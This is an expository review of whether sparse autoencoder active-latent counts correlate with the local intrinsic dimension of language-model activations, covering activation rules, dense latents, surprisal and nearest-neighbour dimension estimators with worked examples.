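# Do sparse autoencoder active counts track the local intrinsic dimension of language-model activations?

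## The question and the two quantities it compares

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break down the internal states of a larger one into simpler parts. Researchers today use it mainly on large language models, whose internal states are long lists of numbers that a person cannot read directly. Each of the autoencoder's many units ideally stands for one recognisable concept. It activates a few of these units for each piece of text, and the number varies from text to text.

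The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the points vary. It can be far smaller than the number of coordinates used to record each point. Researchers have used both intrinsic dimension and the active count to gauge how complicated a language model's internal state is. It is an open question whether the two rise and fall together, and whether either merely tracks how improbable the text was under the model.

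### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. Qwen3-8B, the main model in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, by Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a long text as a cloud of these points. A token's activation depends on its context, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers and "bank" in a sentence about loans have different points.

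Researchers expect to be able to split an activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, into readable parts because of a working assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space and forms an activation by adding up the directions of the concepts present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". Researchers call such concepts features. A model can represent many more features than an activation has coordinates, because only a few features are present in any one activation.

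The sparse autoencoder exploits this scarcity. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds the input from what gets through. In a sparse one, as the primer in *Position* (2025) explains, the middle layer can be wider than the input, but nearly all of it must be zero on any single input. The work takes two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

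$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

Each entry of $a$ is the value of one unit, or latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the nonzero latents' directions, plus the constant $b_{dec}$. The set of all the directions is called the dictionary. For example, in *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

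Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of nonzero latents low. These aims conflict. Stępień and colleagues report that, for a common type of autoencoder, doubling the average number of active latents per token from about 19 to about 38 increased the share of variance explained in the activations only from 83.1% to 85.7%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct choice along this curve, though most researchers treat it as a matter of convenience. They trained an autoencoder with only 5 active latents on synthetic data whose inputs contained 11 known features on average. It mixed several features into single latents and so rebuilt the inputs with a mean squared error of 2.73. An autoencoder built by hand from the true features, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88. A low error is therefore poor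 evidence that the latents match the features, and the number of active latents depends partly on the chosen limit.

### The active count

The active count is the number of latents with a nonzero value on one token. Papers usually write it L0, though many use the same symbol for the average over all tokens. That average is a single number, so it can't be correlated with local dimension across tokens. Small values complicate the count in practice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats a latent as active when its absolute value exceeds a threshold, typically 0.00001, and also reports how many of the largest latents it takes to reach 75% or 95% of the total. If four latents have the values 6, 2, 1 and 1, the plain count is four, but the 75% count is two, because the largest two make up 80% of the total.

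The count does not record which latents are active, a set called the support. Two tokens may each have forty active latents and share none of them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines the support under controlled changes of meaning and reports a mismatch between how much the meaning changes and how much the support changes. This is a reason not to read the latents too literally as a list of concepts, although it concerns which latents are active rather than how many.

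Some sparse autoencoders use exactly K latents on every token, so their active counts have no variation to explain. In others, the count varies from token to token. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows a distribution of counts with two peaks, with most tokens around the main one. The lower peak comes from the marker that opens each text, whose activation is easy to reconstruct and took only 10 latents. According to the paper, the ideal would be a single latent.

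### Intrinsic dimension, global and local

Latitude, longitude and altitude together give a train's position on a mountain railway, but the distance along the track is enough to locate it. The track therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one, however much it bends. Osman and colleagues similarly define intrinsic dimension as the effective number of degrees of freedom needed to describe the data.

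Intrinsic dimension can vary within a cloud of points. If a cloud consists of a line that runs into a flat sheet, which in turn touches a solid ball, a point can move without leaving the cloud in one independent direction on the line (forwards and backwards count as one), two on the sheet, and three inside the ball. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions near a particular point, whereas global intrinsic dimension is a single figure for the whole cloud. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) calculates the global figure as the harmonic mean of the local ones. If each part of this cloud held a third of the points, that mean would be about 1.6, which doesn't match the dimension of any part.

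A stratified space is a space made of pieces of different dimensions. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, conjecture that the vectors inside language models form one. They took text samples from six sources, sorted the final-layer vectors of Llama-3.2-1B into five groups, and found dimensions between 2 and 16. They fixed the number of groups beforehand and measured dimension by counting the directions that account for 75% of a group's variance, which is cruder than an estimate at a single point.

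*Less is More* (2025) estimates the local intrinsic dimension at each of 60,000 token vectors from RoBERTa, an older language model, using only the 128 nearest vectors. The estimates vary widely from token to token in dialogues, Wikipedia text and Reddit comments. Such estimates are based on how fast distances grow from nearer to farther neighbours. They can change with the number of neighbours used, because the same data can appear to have different dimensions at different scales.

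### Surprisal

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the example "The capital of France is...", where "Paris" should have a much lower surprisal than "Tokyo". With base-2 logarithms, a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

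The model computes the probability of "Paris" from the activation at the token before it. It uses the activation at "Paris", which already includes that token, to predict what follows. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) therefore separates the surprisal of the token just read from the entropy of the next prediction, which is the average surprisal under the model's own probabilities. The two can differ sharply, as when the first fragment of a rare place name is very unexpected but leaves almost no doubt about the second.

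### Why the count and the dimension might agree

Suppose that the activations of a word in restaurant reviews are sums of three features, for praise, formality and certainty, each present to a degree that differs from one review to the next:

$$x = m_1 f_1 + m_2 f_2 + m_3 f_3$$

Here the $f$ are fixed directions and the $m$ are amounts. A little more praise moves the activation along $f_1$, and a little more formality moves it along $f_2$. If the three amounts vary independently, and no direction is a combination of the other two, the activations fill out a three-dimensional region, so the local dimension equals the number of features present. With only one feature, the points would lie on a line, and with two they would lie on a plane. An autoencoder with the right features would activate one latent for each feature present, so its active count would equal the local intrinsic dimension.

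Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that one advantage of sparse autoencoders is that the number of nonzero latents can grow or shrink with the complexity of each sample. For example, a handwritten "1" may need fewer degrees of freedom than an "8". This is an intuition about what a good autoencoder should do, not a measurement on language models.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, go further and treat both quantities as the number of concepts needed to explain an activation. If both readings were right, the two numbers would have to agree. They found that intrinsic dimension rose steadily with a token's position in the text, whereas the training objective of standard autoencoders assumes the same distribution of active counts at every position. However, they estimated dimension across many texts at a fixed position rather than around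 individual tokens, and a trained autoencoder's active counts could still grow along the text despite the assumption in its objective.

The simple argument also has premises that can be false, most obviously that each feature varies along a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies features that form manifolds, such as a circle, and several latents may then together represent one feature.

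The active count is unlikely to equal the intrinsic dimension exactly, because their rough magnitudes differ. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found that well-formed texts mostly have dimensions between 5 and 15. Stępień and colleagues set their autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B to averages of 20 to 320 active latents. The comparison is loose, because the dimensions were measured on whole texts and the researchers chose the averages. But the two quantities can correlate without being equal. For example, a count that was always ten times the dimension would correlate with it perfectly.

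### What depends on the answer

Researchers often read the active count as the number of concepts in a token, and some now design autoencoders around that reading. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini score the complexity of 1,024-token passages from 0 to 10. They trained a linear formula to predict the score from the activation at a passage's last token, and gave activations with higher predicted scores more latents. In their illustration, the number of latents runs from 103 for simple texts to 394 for complex ones. The count therefore follows complexity by design, and the complexity score is a model's rating of the text, which doesn't measure the geometry of the activations.

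Stępień and colleagues add a small network that predicts how many latents each input needs, and they state explicitly that this aligns the length of the explanation with the local intrinsic dimension of the data. Their evidence consists of examples. Pictures of a single bird against a plain background get few latents, while pictures with several objects or with writing in them get many. For language, sentences that take more context and knowledge to understand get higher counts. These examples fit the claim, but they would also fit a count that tracked visual clutter or rarity. The paper contains no estimates of dimension to compare with the counts.

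### Three relations to keep apart

No published study appears to report how the active count correlates with local intrinsic dimension token by token. The case that the two are related rests on the argument from independent features and on indirect results.

The active count could instead follow surprisal, since an unexpected token may add more new information and so activate more latents. Rarity could also make the count too low, because an autoencoder trained on few examples of a feature may have no latent for it. Neither explanation requires the activations to have any particular geometry.

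The relation between dimension and surprisal has received more attention, but the results conflict. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between a prompt's dimension and its average surprisal. Pedashenko and colleagues found essentially none after controlling for text length. Length alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Viswanathan and colleagues cut all of their 2,244 prompts to 1,024 tokens. Both groups also measured whole texts, and a relation across texts need not hold across the tokens within a text.

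Even if the active count and the intrinsic dimension each correlate with surprisal, they may not correlate with each other. If both correlations with surprisal were 0.7, the correlation between count and dimension could still be anywhere from just below zero to one.

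## What determines how many latents fire on a token

The encoder gives every latent a score for how far the activation extends in the directions the latent responds to. The activation rule ($\sigma$ in the encoder's formula) then determines which latents fire, meaning which ones keep a value above zero. One common rule gives every token the same active count. Under other rules the count varies, partly for reasons that have little to do with geometry, such as the length of the activation vector or how common the token was in the training text.

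### Four activation rules

The simplest rule, ReLU, keeps every positive score. Nothing then limits the number of active latents, so researchers add a penalty during training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this design as their baseline, with the objective

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The penalty depends on how large these values are and only indirectly on how many latents are active, a number that can differ from token to token. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that shrinking the encoder's weights and enlarging the decoder's to match would lower the penalty without changing the number of active latents.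 To prevent this, researchers usually keep every decoder direction at length one.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe why a ReLU count tends to be too high. A latent's score may be slightly positive even when its feature is absent. ReLU keeps that score, and a value of 0.01 adds as much to the count as a value of 10. Lowering all the latent's scores by a constant would remove these false positives but make the values too small when the feature is present.

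TopK keeps the K highest scores on each token, so it needs no sparsity penalty and the active count is always K. Because the count never varies, its correlation with local dimension is undefined. Gao and colleagues, who popularised TopK for language models, call the fixed number "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain only the average count.

Some tokens can activate fewer than K latents in a TopK autoencoder, because many of these autoencoders apply ReLU after the selection, which sets any selected latent with a negative score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the K highest scores are almost always positive for reasonable choices of K. However, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kth highest score is frequently negative as K grows. Its autoencoders for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, allowed up to 128 active latents per token.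 Even when the count varies, it cannot exceed K, so it does not distinguish between tokens that reach that limit.

Researchers can also get a varying count from a TopK autoencoder by replacing the TopK rule after training with a fixed threshold, so that every latent with a score above it fires. When Gao and colleagues did this, reconstruction was as good as with TopK if the average count was below the K used in training, and worse if it was above. The difference disappeared when they trained on a weighted sum of two reconstruction errors, one with K latents and one with 4K. Researchers can therefore test the correlation on existing TopK dictionaries, although those dictionaries' latents were trained with the same number firing on every token.

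BatchTopK applies the limit to each batch, the group of tokens processed together in training, rather than to each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times K$ highest scores among the $n$ tokens in a batch. Suppose K is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with scores 9, 7, 5 and 1 and the other with 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. The four highest scores are 9, 7, 5 and 3, so three latents fire on the first token and one on the second, whereas TopK would activate two on each.

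During training, then, a token's count depends on which other tokens share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training. They take the smallest surviving score in each of several batches and use the average as a single threshold for all latents and tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same procedure. Comparisons between counts and local intrinsic dimension should use this fixed threshold, so that a token's count does not depend on the rest of its batch.

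Kola Ayonrinde's *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* introduces Mutual Choice autoencoders, which work almost identically to BatchTopK. It also proposes a Feature Choice rule, which gives each latent a quota of tokens and activates it on those where its score is highest. The number of active latents per token still varies, because many latents can fire on the same token. AdaptiveK sets the number of active latents according to a predicted complexity score.

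JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which the autoencoder learns. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a lower one becomes zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a penalty on the count itself:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_0$$

Here $\|a\|_0$ is the active count, so each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever its value. The thresholds are hard to learn because a tiny change in one usually doesn't switch any latent on or off for a given token, so the loss stays the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate how the average loss over many tokens changes with each threshold, using the tokens whose scores lie very close to it.

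JumpReLU matters in practice because Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses it. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say they chose it partly because it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. The autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also use it.

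Lubana and colleagues compare TopK and BatchTopK with JumpReLU by treating a limit on the number of active latents as equivalent to a penalty on each one. TopK has a separate penalty for every token, which adjusts so that exactly K latents are active. BatchTopK has one penalty for the whole batch. JumpReLU has one penalty for all tokens, which the researcher sets directly as $\lambda$. A shared penalty allows some tokens to have more active latents than others.

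### When a latent is worth its penalty

What a price per latent implies is easiest to see for an orthonormal dictionary, in which all directions have length one and stand at right angles to one another. Leave out the decoder's constant and write the activation as $x = \sum_i c_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $c_i$ is its coefficient, which for simplicity is positive. Let $S$ be the set of active latents. By Pythagoras' theorem, the errors along the different directions simply add up:

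$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_0 = \sum_{i \in S}\left[(c_i-a_i)^2+\lambda\right] + \sum_{i \notin S} c_i^2$$

An active latent does best with the value $a_i = c_i$, which leaves no error along its direction and costs $\lambda$. An inactive latent costs nothing in penalty but leaves an error of $c_i^2$. The loss is therefore lowest when a latent fires only if

$$c_i^2 > \lambda$$

For an activation with coefficients 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, the squares are 9, 4, 1 and 0.25. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, only the first two squares exceed it, so two latents fire. The total loss is 4.25, with 3 from the two penalties and 1.25 from the remaining error. Activating the third latent as well would reduce the error by 1 but add a penalty of 1.5, raising the total to 4.75.

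The training method gives the same result. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the condition under which a latent's threshold $\theta$ stops changing, and for an orthonormal dictionary this condition reduces to $\theta^2 = \lambda$.

In the example, any $\lambda$ between 1 and 4 gives two active latents, because no squared coefficient lies in that range. A similar gap may help to explain a result from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who trained JumpReLU autoencoders on synthetic data with an average of 11 features per input. The average count stayed near 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$. Features in synthetic data are either clearly present or absent. If features in a language model come in every strength from strong to barely detectable, there is no such gap, and the count depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

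With the L1 penalty, the loss along each direction is $(c_i-a_i)^2+\lambda a_i$, which is lowest at $a_i = c_i - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. A latent therefore fires if its coefficient exceeds $\lambda/2$, which is 0.75 when $\lambda$ is 1.5. Three latents fire in the example, and the penalty shrinks their values from 3, 2 and 1 to 2.25, 1.25 and 0.25.

In one version of JumpReLU, the penalty for an additional latent depends on how many are already active on the token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to choose the average count in advance, so they also tried the penalty $\lambda(\|a\|_0/L - 1)^2$, where $L$ is the target. On Gemma 2 9B, the averages came out close to the targets. But because the formula applies to each token separately, it pushes all tokens towards the same count. If the target is 50, activating a 61st latent on a token with 60 raises the penalty, while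 activating a 41st on a token with 40 lowers it, even if that latent hardly improves the reconstruction. An autoencoder trained this way is therefore a poor choice for studying differences in active counts between tokens.

Real dictionaries are far from orthonormal. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes autoencoders with 24,576 latents for activations with 768 coordinates, a space that can contain at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions. When directions overlap, the benefit of one latent depends on which others are already active. Adding a latent can reduce the squared error by at most the square of the remaining error's component along its direction, so the reduction can outweigh the latent's penalty only if that square exceeds $\lambda$.

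A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes all the latents' scores at once instead of working through them one after another in this way. Suppose that an activation is exactly 3 times the direction $d_1$, and that another direction $d_2$ makes an angle with it whose cosine is 0.6. The activation's projection onto $d_2$ has length 1.8, which is above the threshold of about 1.22 for a $\lambda$ of 1.5. An encoder that scored latents by this length alone would fire both, although the first reconstructs the activation exactly. Training can adjust the encoder's weights to suppress the second latent, but any redundant latents that still fire inflate the count.

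In the experiments with 24,576 latents, more than 768 were active with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.0001, which happened with none of the other rules tested. Activations with 768 coordinates can vary in at most 768 independent directions, so these latents can't all have stood for independent directions. The count could still correlate with the local dimension, but its size reflects the threshold.

### Vector length

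Doubling the activation in the example doubles its coefficients to 6, 4, 2 and 1. Their squares are 36, 16, 4 and 1, and three of them exceed 1.5. The count rises from two to three, although the activation's direction is unchanged. The table compares the rules without the constants that a real encoder adds to the scores.

| Rule | Count for 3, 2, 1, 0.5 | Count for 6, 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 3 | 4 |
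| Penalty of 1.5 per active latent | 2 | 3 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the length of every activation raises the active count but leaves nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension unchanged. These estimates depend on ratios between distances, such as the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first, and the ratios stay the same when all the distances double. The same holds within a single data set if one region is an enlarged copy of another, as long as each point's neighbours lie in its own region. Lengthening only one activation can change the estimate, because it moves that point away from its neighbours.

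The activation's length also limits the count. In an orthonormal dictionary, the squared coefficients sum to the squared length of the activation, and each active latent contributes more than $\lambda$ to that sum. The count must therefore be below $\|x\|_2^2/\lambda$, and doubling the length quadruples this limit.

How much this affects a real autoencoder depends on whether its training recipe rescales the activations. Gao and colleagues and Ayonrinde both subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates from every coordinate, then scale the result to length one, so activations no longer differ in length from token to token.

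Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and Lieberum and colleagues for Gemma Scope, instead divide all activations by one constant to bring their mean squared length to 1. They do this so that the same $\lambda$ can work in different parts of a model, where typical lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude. Dividing by a constant preserves the ratios between tokens' activation lengths. After training, Lieberum and colleagues build the constant into the autoencoder's weights so that users can feed in unscaled activations. Bussmann and colleagues list no rescaling among their training details.

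Gemma Scope autoencoders with $\lambda = 0.0006$ have about 50 active latents per token on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. If the orthonormal rule held there, a latent would fire on a token with an activation of typical length when it accounted for more than 0.06% of the squared length, and on a token with an activation twice as long when it accounted for more than 0.015%. The real effect of length could be smaller or larger, since these dictionaries are not orthonormal and longer activations need not have the same mix of features as shorter ones. Activation lengths do differ between tokens. When Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they left out the fixed tokens that introduce the user's message, partly because their activations are much longer than others.

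Scaling every activation to length one solves this problem, but the squared coefficients then add up to 1, so the count depends on how evenly the activation is spread over its features. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02. An activation spread evenly over 40 orthonormal directions has a squared coefficient of 0.025 along each, and all 40 latents fire. Over 60 directions, each squared coefficient is about 0.017, and no latents fire. Real activations are not spread so evenly, and training would adapt the dictionary to them, but the example shows that a count based on a threshold can fall when the number of features rises.

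### Counts measured token by token

Most papers give only the average count, but two from 2024 show how the count varies across tokens. Ayonrinde found a distribution with two peaks in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using texts of 64 tokens. The opening marker needed only 10 latents, probably because no earlier tokens can affect its activation, so the activation is the same every time and the autoencoder can memorize it. A short activation vector cannot be the reason, since Ayonrinde had scaled every activation to length one.

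The marker is also a rare case in which the local dimension is known in advance. Its activations are identical, so they form a single point, which has dimension zero, yet 10 latents fire on it. Even Ayonrinde's ideal of one latent would exceed the dimension. This is possible because a latent can fire on something present in every activation, while dimension depends only on how the activations vary.

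Bussmann and colleagues found a wider spread for BatchTopK, with one latent firing on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The opening marker again produced a peak at the low end, which they take as a sign that BatchTopK uses few latents for activations with little information. The counts therefore have plenty of variation that local dimension might explain. The comparison should exclude markers, however, because the distances between their identical activations are zero and the ratios of those distances are undefined.

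Lieberum and colleagues report the average number of latents active per token for each Gemma Scope autoencoder. They exclude beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. Because these autoencoders never learned to reconstruct the beginning-of-sequence token, the number of latents that fire on it means something different than in the two earlier studies.

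Lieberum and colleagues break down reconstruction error by position in the text. In autoencoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error is close to zero at the first few tokens and then rises quickly. In the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of the model adds its output, the error then continues to rise, but more slowly. Early tokens are evidently easier to reconstruct. They may also need fewer latents, although reconstruction error doesn't measure that. If they do, position alone could make active counts correlate with intrinsic dimension, since Lubana and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension also rises along the text.

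The number of active latents also depends on how often a token appeared in the autoencoder's training data. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that more frequent n-grams (runs of one or more consecutive tokens) activated fewer latents and had lower reconstruction errors in a public set of ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They attribute this to an imbalance in the training text, where some n-grams occur more than a million times as often as others, so the autoencoder can reduce its total error most by devoting latents to the common ones. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

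Rare tokens had higher counts in these autoencoders, whereas missing latents for rare features would have lowered their counts. The count therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's training text, and two autoencoders trained on different texts could give different counts for the same activation. The local dimension of a given set of activations does not depend on which autoencoder is used.

### Dense latents

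The average active count equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 adds 0.0001, and one that fires on one token in five adds 0.2. A few very active latents can therefore supply a noticeable part of the count. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens.

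Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense in this sense in autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. That is still up to 78 dense latents, and these autoencoders averaged fewer than 100 active latents per token. If 70 dense latents each fired on 20% of tokens, they would add an average of 14 active latents per token.

Dense latents seem to reflect something in the activations themselves that is present on a large share of tokens, although researchers had suspected they were a by-product of training. Sun and colleagues took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, identified the part of the activation space that its dense latents cover, removed that part from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the part covered by an equal number of ordinary latents,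 dense latents appeared as before.

Many dense latents, including most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, are paired with a latent that points in nearly the opposite direction. A latent's value cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go either way along a line. Such a pair covers one dimension and adds at most one to the count if only one of the two fires at a time. This fits the simple argument for agreement between count and dimension fairly well, but the pair adds nothing when the quantity is near zero, even though the activations still vary along that line.

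Sun and colleagues then examined what dense latents encode, mainly in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B:

- Some follow position, measured from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- Some, in the early layers, respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as opposed to function words such as "the".
- Some, in the middle layers, fire on long stretches of text and seem to keep track of its current topic.
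- Some, just before the model's output, raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that start with a certain letter. At layer 25 these made up 20% of the dense latents.
- Some lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts but help to set its entropy, or how uncertain the prediction is.
- One pair largely reproduces the single direction along which the activations vary most.

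Sun and colleagues tested the link with entropy by removing the information along these latents' directions, one at a time, and measuring the change in the entropy of the next prediction. For some latents, the change was much larger than for 50 random latents used as a control. At layer 25, the combined value of one pair of latents also correlated strongly with entropy.

Latents in these categories can make the active count vary for reasons other than local dimension. Those that track position or word type can make it differ between the start and the end of a sentence, or between nouns and articles. Those tied to entropy can make it vary with the model's uncertainty about the next token. The mix of latents also depends on the layer. The share of dense latents is stable through the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two, so a correlation measured near the output may not hold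 in the middle. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

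## How nearest-neighbour distances give a dimension at one point

Estimating the local intrinsic dimension of an activation requires only the distances from that activation to its nearest neighbours in a reference set, a fixed collection of other activations, and no trained dictionary. The estimate depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the data lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of data points inside it. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in a solid it grows eightfold. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$.

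Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, give the relation behind this rule. If the reference set has $N$ points and the $k$th nearest neighbour of $x$ lies at distance $r_k$, then approximately

$$\frac{k}{N} \approx f(x)\, V_d\, r_k^d$$

Here $f(x)$ is the density of the data around $x$, and $V_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius one. The relation holds if the density barely changes inside the ball and the data there are close to flat. The density is unknown, but it cancels out when we compare the counts at two radii. If 10 points lie within distance 1 and 80 within distance 2, the count grows eightfold when the radius doubles, so the dimension is $\log 8/\log 2 = 3$.

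*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) defines the dimension at a point as the limit of this growth rate as the radius shrinks to zero. A finite reference set has no neighbours at arbitrarily small distances, so every estimate describes the growth over some range of distances.

### The maximum-likelihood estimate

Comparing two radii wastes most of the information in the distances. Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), use all $k$ of them. They treat the neighbours as a Poisson process, in which points fall independently of one another at a constant average density. Take $r_k$ as the outer radius. Each of the $k-1$ points inside it then lies within distance $r$ of the centre with probability $(r/r_k)^d$. Differentiating this gives the probability density of a single distance, $d\,r^{d-1}/r_k^d$,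 and the log-likelihood of all $k-1$ distances is

$$\log L(d) = (k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log r_j - (k-1)\,d\log r_k$$

The best estimate is the $d$ that makes the observed distances most probable. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose a token's six nearest neighbours lie at the distances below, so $k$ is 6 and the outer radius is 10. The logarithms are natural.

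| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| $\log(10/\text{distance})$ | 0.693 | 0.357 | 0.223 | 0.105 | 0.051 | – |

The five logarithms add up to 1.430 and average 0.286, so the estimate is 1/0.286, or about 3.5. When most neighbours lie near the outer radius, their logarithms are small and the estimate is high, which makes sense because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

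The formula overestimates the dimension on average because it inverts a noisy mean. Levina and Bickel show that dividing the sum by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes this bias. In the example, the estimate falls from 3.5 to 4/1.430, or 2.8. At $k = 100$, the correction lowers the estimate by only 1%.

### The noise in one token's estimate

Moving the nearest neighbour in the example from 5 to 6 would raise the corrected estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. An estimate from so few distances depends heavily on where a handful of points happen to fall. Under the model's assumptions, the logarithms behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, and the corrected estimate has the variance

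$$\text{Var}(\hat d) = \frac{d^2}{k-3}$$

The estimate's standard deviation, as a fraction of the true dimension, is therefore $1/\sqrt{k-3}$. That is 58% for the six neighbours in the example, 24% for $k = 20$, 10% for $k = 100$ and 3% for $k = 1{,}000$.

Suppose two tokens both have a true dimension of 10 and their neighbourhoods don't overlap. At $k = 20$, each estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3.4. One token could easily be estimated at 8 and the other at 12. Noise of this size would weaken any correlation between the estimated dimension and the active count.

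An average over a data set varies much less than an estimate at one point. Levina and Bickel argue that $n$ points with $k$ neighbours each behave like $n/k$ roughly independent groups, so the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 10,000 points and $k = 20$, there are about 500 groups, and the relative standard deviation falls from 24% to about 1%. In their simulations with normally distributed data, the predicted standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the actual one. A precise published average therefore does not imply that single-token values computed with the same $k$ are precise.

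Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the pointwise estimates. Binnie and colleagues explain that the harmonic mean is better because the logarithms estimate $1/d$, and averaging them over all points before inverting once is more accurate than inverting a noisy value at each point. The improvement is largest when $k$ is small. The harmonic mean doesn't help with a single token, which has only one neighbourhood.

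### TwoNN and GRIDE

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours, so the data need to be flat and evenly dense only over a very short distance. It computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ at every point. Under the same assumptions as before, these ratios follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of points with a ratio above $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. Plotting minus the logarithm of that share against $\log\mu$ should therefore give a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. Facco and colleagues recommend leaving out the largest ratios, which are noisier, when fitting the line.

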